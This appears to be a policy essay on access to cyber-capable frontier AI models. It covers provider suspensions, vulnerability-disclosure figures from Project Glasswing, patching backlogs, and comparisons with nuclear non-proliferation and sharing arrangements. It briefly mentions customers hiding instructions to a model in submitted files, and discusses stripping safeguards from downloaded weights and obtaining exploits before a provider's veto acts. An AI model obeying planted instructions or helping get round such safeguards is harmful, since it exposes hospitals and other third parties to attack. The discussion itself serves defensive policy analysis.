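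A second provider helps most if the two are unlikely to fail together. Suppose each is unavailable for 19 days a year. If the interruptions are independent, both are unavailable on the same day about once a year, since (19/365)² × 365 ≈ 1. If half of each provider's lost time comes from government orders that cover both, both are unavailable for almost ten days a year. Two American providers share this risk, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests. A provider in another country would reduce it, but the company would then depend on that country's government, and perhaps on a weaker model.

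Switching to another model also takes work. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check first whether the replacement satisfies their own policies, customer contracts, data rules and industry regulations. Companies also need to find every tool that uses the original model, including other suppliers' products that call it in the background. A company that starts this work only after a suspension begins may lose several days before it can use another model.

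A model that the company downloads and runs itself would keep working through any dispute in Washington. Anthropic's own tests are some evidence that such a model would be useful. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable had in the Amazon report, and Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. But those flaws were simple, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would handle the hard searches for which organisations wanted Mythos. The hardware is also expensive to keep in reserve. A model with 350 gigabytes of weights needs at least five processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the code it reads. For the Dutch company, the most practical combination is probably a modest local model for urgent routine work and a second provider for the rest.

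Holding a frontier model's weights would give the company the strongest model and the most independence, similar to what the US Department of War has with Claude on its isolated networks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers this through its cyber programme. A foreign customer would also face the clearest form of export control, because sending it the weights transfers the technology itself. The customer would need a provider willing to send replacement weights, and Commerce could block those later. In Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the November rule also requires a licence for the advanced chips, except for qualifying companies with American headquarters or parents. The company would then have to protect the weights from the world's most capable thieves, and a theft would endanger every organisation the model could be used to attack.

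## Protecting organisations that never use the model

Most hospitals, water utilities and small businesses will never have an account with access to a Mythos or Daybreak model, but they can still benefit from one. A supplier may use it to fix software that a hospital runs, a security firm may use it to test the hospital's systems, or the hospital may buy a scanning product that uses the model internally.

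### Fixes in shared software

Administrators around the world use OpenSSH to log in to computers remotely. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code in OpenSSH that a stranger could reach before logging in, even if the administrator had switched off the feature it belonged to. Anthropic sent patches to the maintainers. Their first fix, in version 10.5, left two gaps, which Claude also found. With version 10.6, strangers can reach about a fifth less of OpenSSH's code before logging in.

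Nobody had found an exploitable flaw in that code. The change removed a place where one might have existed, and the hospital benefits by installing an ordinary update.

Some fixes reach organisations only through their suppliers. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that Anthropic says billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have patched it, but hospitals don't usually install wolfSSL themselves. If the maker of a patient monitor has built the library into its product, the hospital has to wait for that company to issue its own update.

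For code that only the hospital runs, somebody has to examine the hospital's own systems.

### Anthropic's rules for services and products

By default, approval under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covers only an organisation's own security work. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs further approval for each service or product. Anthropic sorts these into three categories.

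| | Who prompts the model | What the client sees | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | The approved firm's staff | Finished work that the staff have reviewed, such as a report or patched code | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | The product; the client may start or configure it but can't direct the model | The product's results, not the model's raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention on |
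| Unconstrained product | The client, in many cases | Possibly the model's responses as written | Not available |

In October Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services, so constrained products are a recent addition. An applicant explains how its offering works and names a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. A firm that serves clients without this approval can lose its place in the program.

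If the hospital hires a testing firm with an approved managed service, the firm's staff run the model against the patient portal and write up what they find. The hospital doesn't need security keys, background checks or anyone who knows how to prompt the model. But it has to trust the firm, whose staff will know about any weaknesses they find before the hospital does.

Claude Security, the Anthropic scanner that has run on Mythos 5 since August, also doesn't give customers direct access to the model. It returns a list of flaws, each with a category, a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The scan doesn't give the customer access to Mythos for other work, so an engineer who wants help applying a fix uses whichever model the company already has.

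Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when users have direct access and can steer the model towards harm. This argument is sound for a product that returns only patches, because the customer can't ask for an exploit. A list of unfixed flaws is more dangerous, because a criminal with a stolen copy of a company's code could use it too. Anthropic says Claude Security is for code the customer owns, so protection depends heavily on how well Anthropic can check ownership. A customer might also hide instructions to the model in submitted files, though Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to keep the model within its intended task.

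### OpenAI's ban on passing Daybreak on

As of early December, OpenAI's general Daybreak rules don't allow customer-facing products. Customers may not resell Daybreak access, embed it in a product or use it for "downstream product traffic". OpenAI refers companies that want to do any of this to a separate Daybreak Partner Program, but its overview of Daybreak doesn't set out what partners may offer.

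The rules are less clear for firms that test other organisations' systems. OpenAI limits Daybreak to "approved internal use", but allows customers to work on systems they don't own if they have explicit permission to test them. A firm whose own staff test a hospital's portal with the hospital's consent seems to satisfy the second rule but may break the first. It would be sensible to ask OpenAI before starting. Anthropic avoids the ambiguity by classing all client work as external and requiring a separate application for it.

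### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

On May 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that about 50 Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. The partners assessed their own code, Anthropic published the total, and there is no sign that an outsider checked it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser.

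There is much more information about Anthropic's own search for flaws in open-source software, which it counts separately. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) tracks each possible flaw from when a model first flags it to when a patch is released. The dashboard's figures cover all severities and several Claude models.

| Stage | Count on November 2, 2026 | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Nobody but Claude |
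| Reviewed | 6,376 | Six outside security firms that Anthropic engaged |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | The same firms |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | The firms for 1,862; no independent reviewer for 3,225 |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers replied, though not necessarily to agree |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers released the fixes; Anthropic counted them |
| Installed by users | No figure | Nobody |

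The 94.2% confirmation rate doesn't necessarily apply to the whole list of candidates, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious findings for review and the rest may be weaker. The rate also includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, perhaps because attackers couldn't normally reach the code.

The firms confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic has reported only 1,862 by that route. Some of the other 4,147 will be duplicates. Anthropic also says it hasn't had the capacity to report many of the flaws it knows to be real.

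The last row matters most to the hospital, because a released patch protects only those who install it. Anthropic acknowledges that its patch count doesn't show how widely users have installed the patches.

### Disputes over the figures

Critics have questioned these numbers since the spring. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but wrote, "There's something fishy about the data that I don't understand." He objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

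Anthropic can't publish unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so it keeps a ledger of hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text of each finding. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can recompute its hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed the text since recording it. A matching hash doesn't show that the flaw was serious or even real.

The most detailed criticism is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Garrity counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, against 37,966 candidates, and calls this "a staggering failure". The comparison is unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The dashboard lists 629 fixes rather than 217, and Anthropic's glossary doesn't explain the difference. Even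 629 is only about one in eight of the flaws reported.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Project Glasswing had produced 217 fixes. That can't be right, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release. The ledger leaves out what partners find and fix in their own code, which may be most of the programme's benefit and is the hardest part for outsiders to check.

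The ledger marks about 1,670 findings as duplicates, almost all of them since September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Anthropic had been overcounting, and it lowered three of its totals in November as a result. On this definition, the duplicates don't support Garrity's further claim that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them.

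Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. He also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably more accurate, though some may prefer not to call their own bugs critical. Even so, a headline count of severe flaws based on Claude's ratings is likely to be too high.

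### Why patching became the bottleneck

A model can search a thousand projects at once, but each flaw it finds creates work for people. Somebody has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to understand the report, design a patch that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it.

By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to slow down its reports. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. Anthropic's March policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026), had promised to pace reports to suit maintainers and to suggest fixes where possible.

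The backlog has grown since then. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws and 97 known patches as of May 22. Over the next 164 days, the totals rose by 3,491 reports and 532 patches, or about 21 reports and three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the 4,458 flaws still open on November 2, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog may be smaller, because maintainers will reject some reports and Anthropic misses some patches that they don't announce.

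In May, Anthropic could reasonably explain the low number of patches by the age of the reports, most of which were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed for a fix. That explanation no longer works, because even if all 629 patches had gone to the flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later, although some have probably turned out to be duplicates.

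Organisations that fix their own code move much faster, because they pay engineers to do the work and don't have to persuade a stranger to accept a patch. Business customers used Claude Security, then running on a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. In December Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Both figures come from Anthropic, and some of the 18,000 issues may be minor.

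Anthropic has tried to get round its shortage of reviewers with its free OSS Scanner, which sends unchecked findings to the maintainers of projects that sign up and leaves the checking to them. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 of the scanner's reports. Its maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-examined one, so the scanner may do better elsewhere. Still, volunteers who have to read about four reports to find one minor flaw may find the work a burden.

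Maintainers will soon have less time for each report. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, cuts the period before the company makes a flaw public from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the change applies to flaws reported from January 1, 2027, and doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed. Anthropic's reason is that if one model can find a flaw, another increasingly will too, so keeping it secret for longer protects fewer people. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, is also shortening its deadline but won't reach 30 days until January 2028.

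Anthropic has some grounds for thinking that 30 days is enough time to patch a flaw. In May it said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. But that average covers only completed patches, and the great majority of the flaws had not been fixed. If a maintainer misses the deadline, attackers get the details before users have a patch to install. Anthropic says it will agree separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

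### Money and credits for maintainers

In April, Anthropic donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic said the money was meant to help maintainers respond to the new conditions. It later partnered with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort through bug reports.

The same two security bodies manage a joint pledge of $12.5 million from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* describes the pledge as help against AI-driven threats. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Google's Evan Kotsovinos says that maintainers need the right tools as well as money.

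The $35 million in credits from August supplies only tools. Anthropic gives the credits through its Defender Advantage Fund to organisations that help maintainers. The fund aims to patch known flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways that other projects can copy, and support designs that resist whole classes of attack, so that maintainers don't have to fix the same kind of mistake repeatedly. TNW (2026) described the fund as a response to the patching problem.

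Credits can pay for a model to reproduce a flaw, draft a patch and write tests, but they don't pay for the time a volunteer spends deciding whether the patch is safe. If automated scanning improves faster than automated repair, more credits could lengthen the queue of unfixed flaws. The cash donations can pay for volunteers' time, but $4 million divided among the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic would be less than $6,000 each.

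### When a patch arrives in time

The safety of an organisation that never uses the model depends on how quickly its supplier finds and patches flaws, how quickly the organisation installs the patches, and what attackers can do in the meantime. Suppose a hospital's supplier gets access to the model on day 0, then takes f days to find a flaw and m more days to make a patch. The supplier publishes the patch on day p = f + m, and the hospital installs it i days later.

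Attackers have two ways to learn of the flaw. They can find it themselves once they have a comparable model, on day a. Or they can work backwards from the patch and have an exploit x days after it appears. The hospital is protected if

p + i ≤ min(a, p + x)

The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers get their model on day 180, and until then they need 30 days to turn a patch into an exploit. The supplier takes 30 days to find the flaw. A quick supplier takes another 60 days to fix it, and a slow one takes another 170.

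| Case | Patch published | Patch installed | Attackers ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick supplier, hospital installs in 14 days | Day 90 | Day 104 | Day 120 | None |
| Quick supplier, hospital installs in 60 days | Day 90 | Day 150 | Day 120 | 30 days |
| Slow supplier, hospital installs in 14 days | Day 200 | Day 214 | Day 180 | 34 days |
| Quick supplier, hospital never installs | Day 90 | Never | Day 120 | Indefinitely |

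The hospital that never installs the patch would have been safe until day 180 if the supplier had done nothing. Publishing the patch exposed it 60 days earlier. This is a real disadvantage for equipment that nobody can easily update, such as an old scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. The hospital that takes 60 days to install the patch is exposed for a month, but it is still better off than with no patch, which would leave it exposed from day 180 onwards.

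Attackers may need less than the 30 days assumed here. If a skilled group needs only a week, even the hospital that installs the patch in 14 days is exposed from day 97 to day 104. Anthropic currently waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, and will wait 30 under the new policy. The delay helps less with open-source software, because anyone can read the patch.

Estimates of when attackers will catch up vary. In June, Anthropic forecast that rival developers would catch up in six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. If that lag also applied to Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, open-weight models would have caught up between early August and early November. The estimates measure different things,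 since a rival company may keep its model behind safeguards, whereas users can remove any safeguards from a model they download. Amodei said in December that Chinese models were generally six to 12 months behind American ones, but he was talking about overall ability.

There is little evidence so far that attackers are exploiting the flaws Anthropic has found. VulnCheck linked 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two of them. However, most of Anthropic's findings are still secret, and victims don't always discover how an intruder got in. Attackers are certainly trying to automate their work. On the day Anthropic shortened its deadlines, Google reported finding an exposed server that held an attacker's system for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into working attacks.

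With a four-month lag, attackers would have their model on day 120, and the slow supplier's hospital would be exposed for 94 days instead of 34. With a 12-month lag, it would not be exposed, because it installs the patch 14 days after publication and attackers need 30 days to exploit the flaw. The hospital that takes 60 days to install the patch would be exposed for 30 days with either lag, because attackers learn of the flaw from the patch.

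## Whether protection differs from placing capability

A hospital that installs a patch becomes safer, but it can't direct the model. Its supplier has extended protection to it by using the model on its behalf and deciding how. A testing firm with Red Team Access can direct the same model itself, for example by having it write an exploit for a system the firm has chosen, within the provider's limits. The provider has therefore placed a capability with the firm, even though the firm has never held the weights.

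### Five questions about four arrangements

An organisation can benefit from a model by receiving finished patches, hiring a managed service provider, using the model directly through an API, or holding a copy of the weights. The answers in the table are judgements based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules. Neither company classifies its customers this way.

| | Finished patches | Managed service | Direct API access | Held copy of the weights |
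|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on each use? | The supplier | The firm's staff, on a job the client has ordered | The user | The holder |
| Who can refuse? | The supplier can decline to make a patch, and the organisation can decline to install it | The client, the firm and the provider | The provider, through training, classifiers or closing the account | Nobody outside; trained refusals remain until the holder removes them |
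| Can the organisation turn the power on a third party? | No, though attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch | Only by deceiving or corrupting the firm's staff, or by misusing a report | Yes, unless the provider stops it in time | Yes |
| Can anyone copy it? | Yes, and copying spreads the protection | The reports, but not the model | The answers and, through distillation, some abilities, but not the full weights | Yes, exactly and cheaply |
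| Can the provider withdraw it? | Not after installation | Future work, but not finished reports | Future use, but not answers already sent | No, unless it controls a key the machine needs |

A managed service places the capability with the testing firm, whose staff direct the model, and extends protection to the client, which gets a report. The client still has some influence, since it chooses what to test and could falsely claim to own a rival's website. But the firm's staff would have to believe the claim and carry out the attack, and they can ask for proof of ownership.

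Finished patches can't be taken back, which is an advantage for the organisation that receives them. A hospital that installed one in May 2026 kept it through the June suspension.

### Does hosting only extend protection?

A provider could argue that customers who never hold the weights receive only protection, because the provider can block an answer or end the service. Anthropic's current terms allow it to narrow or withdraw a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

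These powers only let the provider refuse, however. The provider doesn't choose the target, decide when to attack it or run the finished exploit. Suppose a power company's red team tests its own login server on Monday and a supplier's server on Tuesday. The provider may not know whether the supplier agreed. The red team directs the testing, and the provider can block it only if the provider notices something wrong.

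How much the veto is worth depends on how many answers a particular harm requires. Suppose a dishonest approved customer sends a series of harmful requests. The provider recognises each one with probability q, independently of the others, and the first time it does so it blocks the answer and closes the account. The customer will have received, on average,

(1 − q) / q

harmful answers by then. That is one answer if q is 50%, nine if q is 10% and 99 if q is 1%. A customer with downloaded weights faces no such limit.

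These probabilities are invented, but they show that hosting protects much better against some crimes than others. Copying a model through distillation takes thousands or millions of answers, so closing an account can stop it early. A break-in may take a single exploit. If q is 10%, the customer gets that exploit on the first attempt nine times out of ten. q may well be low for Red Team customers, because writing exploits is the work the provider approved them to do.

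Anthropic's rules for client work also count against the claim that hosting the model is enough to make access purely protective. Anthropic approves managed services, whose clients never prompt the model, but doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt it, even though it hosts the model in both cases. If hosting were enough, Anthropic would have no reason to treat the two differently.

Direct access therefore places a capability with customers, under conditions the provider can partly enforce. A lower tier places less capability with them. A Defense Access customer can use the model to analyse malware but, if the safeguards work, can't use it to develop an attack.

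### How an ally can have nuclear protection without a bomb

Governments faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when the countries with nuclear weapons wanted to protect their allies without creating more nuclear powers. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published online by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contains the rules they agreed in 1968. In Article I, states with nuclear weapons promise not to transfer them, or "control over such weapons", to anyone, "directly, or indirectly", and in Article II the other states promise not to receive the weapons or control over them.

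A country could therefore break the treaty by giving somebody else control over a weapon, even if it kept the weapon itself. A similar rule for AI models would cover direct API access as well as downloads, because a customer who directs the model has at least some control over it.

An ally can still be protected without either. The members of NATO, the American-led military alliance, agree in Article 5 of its founding treaty to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In December 1996, before the alliance admitted its first members from the former Soviet bloc, NATO ministers declared that they had "no intention, no plan, and no reason" to deploy nuclear weapons on new members' territory. The newcomers would nevertheless be full members in all respects.

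In Hansard's *HL Deb 22 January 1997 vol 577 cc57-8WA* (1997), part of the British Parliament's official record, Lord Kennet asked whether this meant NATO had committed itself never to deploy weapons there. The minister, Baroness Chalker, replied only that NATO foresaw no future need to do so. A month later, in Hansard's *HL Deb 20 February 1997 vol 578 c59WA* (1997), she called the statement a firm political declaration and confirmed that it was compatible with Article 5. Kennet had quoted the government's earlier assurance that the Article 5 guarantee, "including its nuclear component", would cover new members.

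Poland, for example, joined NATO in 1999 but has no nuclear weapons and can't order anyone to use one. An enemy that threatens Poland still has to consider whether the American president would respond with nuclear weapons, and Poland is safer if the enemy thinks he might. Poland can argue for a policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, but it can't use the weapons to threaten a neighbour on its own, and it has nothing to copy.

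Poland can't make the president keep the promise either. Its protection depends on a decision that another government would make in the middle of a crisis. A hospital with an installed patch is in a better position, because the patch works whatever its supplier later decides.

### Bombs on an ally's territory

Some NATO members have a closer arrangement, called nuclear sharing. Hood (2025) explains in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Gordian Knot* that the United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. In peacetime, the weapons remain under American custody and control. In a war, the United States could authorise the host countries' forces to use them, and those forces train for it.

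Many countries think this breaks the treaty. They argue that putting a bomb in another country is a transfer, as is training that country's forces to use it. In their view, a host country that takes part in nuclear planning, or whose pilots could drop the bomb, also gains control. NATO's members reply that a transfer happens only if the weapon is in another country and control has also passed. They also say the treaty doesn't cover training or joint planning. The United States defends the wartime handover differently, by arguing that the treaty doesn't apply in war.

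Hood thinks the wartime argument is wrong. Under Article X, a state that wants to leave the treaty because of extraordinary events must give three months' notice, which would make little sense if the treaty lapsed automatically when a war began. She thinks Articles I and II can't settle the other questions, because "transfer" can mean either moving something or handing over control of it. She thinks opponents of sharing would do better to rely on Article VI, which obliges states to pursue nuclear disarmament. Colangelo (2025), in *The Legality of Nuclear-Weapons Sharing Arrangements Under International Law*, argues that certain sharing agreements are legal.

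Some of this ambiguity suited the governments involved. American officials wrote in *Questions Most Likely to be Asked* (National Security Archive, 1967), a briefing paper on the draft treaty, that the Soviet Union understood the American interpretation but couldn't be expected to approve NATO's arrangements publicly. This is only the American account. Alberque (2017) records that Russia accused the United States and its allies of violating the treaty in April 2015. In 2023, Russia began sending its own nuclear weapons to Belarus, which President Vladimir Putin justified by citing what the Americans had done.

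The software arrangement most like nuclear sharing is an encrypted copy of the weights in a customer's data centre, with the provider holding the key. The provider would need to decide in advance exactly when it would release the key, because it couldn't supervise each use afterwards.

### France's offer to its neighbours

In March 2026 France offered its neighbours an arrangement between Poland's and Germany's. President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would allow its nuclear-armed aircraft to be temporarily deployed to allied countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026). Allies could take part in exercises, and their conventional forces could support French nuclear operations, but France alone would decide whether to use the weapons. Talks had begun with eight countries. OSW (2026), a Polish research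 institute, adds that France had no plans to station nuclear weapons abroad.

The offer has since led to some action. Höller (2026) reports in *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence 'vanguard' in Europe* that a German air base near Cologne temporarily hosted a nuclear-capable Rafale jet, though this doesn't mean the jet carried a bomb. By October, France was working with ten countries, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said his country had no plans to have nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime but wanted information and a part in the project.

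Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) identifies preventing proliferation as one of the offer's aims. An ally that trusts its protector has less reason to build its own nuclear weapons. Keeping control of the weapons also helps make the offer politically possible in France. The Jerusalem Post reports that France designed the plan to be acceptable across its political spectrum, including to the far-right party that was leading the polls for the next presidential election. Similarly, an AI provider's government may tolerate foreign customers more readily if the provider can still stop them from using the model.

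### The nuclear fuel bank

Reactor fuel is a closer comparison to hosted access than weapons are. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs mainly rely on. Most power reactors need fuel with about 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can produce both, so enrichment technology is dual-use.

A country that buys its nuclear fuel abroad may worry that a supplier will cut it off in a political dispute. It could build an enrichment plant to protect itself, but its neighbours would then worry that it might build a bomb. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, so other countries can't easily tell it not to build the plant.

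The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for such countries. The IAEA finished stocking it in 2019 with about 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A member state can buy some if exceptional circumstances interrupt its supply and it can't get fuel on the market or from another government. The buyer has to accept full IAEA inspections, have no unresolved problems with the inspectors, and pay in advance, but it doesn't have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

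The IAEA would supply the fuel without the technology used to make it, just as an AI provider sells a model's answers without its weights. In both cases, the customer uses the product routinely and will need more later.

The fuel bank's customers receive fuel that would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon, whereas a Red Team customer can ask a model for a working exploit. The fuel bank is therefore more like a product that scans a customer's code and returns only patches.

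The fuel bank also provides a fallback under rules set in advance, which hosted access lacks. A reactor operator whose supplier stops deliveries for political reasons can apply to an international agency for fuel. A Dutch or Japanese company that lost Mythos 5 in June 2026 had no such fallback. A standby agreement could give a verified defender that lost a model through no fault of its own temporary access to another provider's. To help in a case like June's, the agreement would need providers in more than one country.

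Such a reserve would be harder to maintain than a stock of uranium. Uranium keeps for decades, but unused computing time is lost, and one of the world's best models may be ordinary a year later. The providers would have to reserve working processors and keep replacing the models. The reserve would also depend on governments, as the fuel bank does. The fuel bank is in Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China.

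### Where the nuclear comparisons fail

A model protects a hospital only by doing work, and somebody has to make hundreds of small decisions about what it should examine and which results matter. The hospital's own engineers may be the best people to make those decisions, which is a practical reason to place the capability with defenders. Nuclear strategy has no equivalent reason, because a nuclear deterrent succeeds when nobody uses it. Poland therefore loses little day-to-day safety by having no power to launch a missile.

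Weights are also much easier to copy than bombs. Somebody who steals them can make any number of copies, and the owner won't find anything missing because the originals stay where they were. IAEA inspectors can measure a country's uranium and compare the amount with its records, but nobody can count the copies of a file. One theft could therefore defeat a policy of keeping weights from everyone else, whereas one stolen bomb wouldn't spread nuclear weapons to every country.

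Finally, Anthropic and OpenAI are companies, so their customers rely on a contract, whereas NATO's guarantee rests on a treaty between governments that gives allies a permanent place in its discussions. Both companies have rewritten their access rules several times in 2026, and their own government can overrule them. They also can't keep competitors out, because no treaty limits who may train an AI model, and Anthropic itself expected rivals to catch up with Mythos. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a device before 1967, which has kept the official list at five.

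### Sharing benefits through access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains an early example of sharing a technology's benefits without sharing the technology. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. Under Article V, countries without nuclear weapons could get the benefits of such explosions without acquiring the devices, at a price that was to be as low as possible and exclude research and development costs. An international body, with adequate representation of the non-nuclear countries, would arrange the service.

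No country ever received the peaceful nuclear explosions promised in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The idea lost support because of radioactive fallout and cost, so the countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost little when the promise wasn't kept. They would lose more if a similar promise of access to AI failed, because many of them already need that access.

Several researchers have proposed similar ways of sharing AI. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues describe a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership that would give its members access to advanced systems. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and jointly stop others from undercutting the rules. Toh and Jain, who would put regulators in charge of access,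 also want an international body to publish common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes technical standards for the internet.

A programme for cyber defence could be fairly cheap. If an international fund gave the national cybersecurity agencies of 150 countries $500,000 each in usage credits, the total would be $75 million, less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic set aside for Glasswing. Under Article V's pricing rule, the agencies would pay for computing but not for developing the model, so the same money would buy more usage. Outsiders can't calculate how much more, because Anthropic doesn't publish its computing costs.

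The agencies would also need people who could use the results. A country with three government security engineers can't fix 500 flaws, however many credits it has. Part of the money might be better spent there on a managed service that finds and fixes the flaws.

If governments get access to a model instead of a copy of its weights, none of them has to guard a file that the most capable intelligence services would like to steal. But the provider, or the government it answers to, could cut off an agency that had done nothing wrong.

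### The case for possession

Supporters of possession reply that a country isn't independent if somebody else can switch off its defences. The June suspension gave them a good example. Better rules for hosted access could make such interruptions rarer, but couldn't rule them out while one government has authority over the servers.

Open weights have benefits besides independence. Toh and Jain, who oppose releasing frontier weights, accept that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages and audit it independently. They also list reproducible research, less dependence on a few providers, and a wider distribution of economic value. They would keep these benefits for less capable models. That compromise works for a school that needs a tutor in Quechua, but does little for a national bank that needs to find flaws before attackers with a frontier model do.

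Nuclear history gives some support to the case for possession. France has long kept its own weapons so that its survival wouldn't depend on an American president's decision, and in his March speech Macron said, "To be free, one needs to be feared." Yet France offers its neighbours no more control over its weapons than the United States offers Poland. If only possession gives independence, the French plan leaves those neighbours dependent on France as well as the United States. They may still be safer, since they would lose protection only if both countries failed them at once.

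Possession doesn't always bring control, however. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had thousands of nuclear warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine gave the warheads up in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. Keeping them would have required Ukraine to gain control of them and then maintain them, at great cost, though some people conclude that it should have done so.

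A country with a copy of a frontier model would have similar problems. It would need chips and engineers to run the copy. If it had a dispute with the provider, it wouldn't get the next model, though its attackers might.

The holder also gets most of the benefit of having the weights, while other people bear much of the risk. If each of the 16 countries reported to have members in Project Glasswing held a copy, and each copy had an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 15% a year. A thief could then attack hospitals in countries that had never held the weights and had no say in distributing them.

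A few jointly run data centres would need far fewer copies. Several governments could each hold part of the key to the weights, so that none could start the model alone. To stop one government from cutting off the others, the system would have to work with, say, any three of five parts, and the data centres would have to be in more than one country. Members would have less independence than with their own copies, but more than a customer of one American company has. A member could still lose access if three of the others turned against it, and the host countries could still seize the machines.
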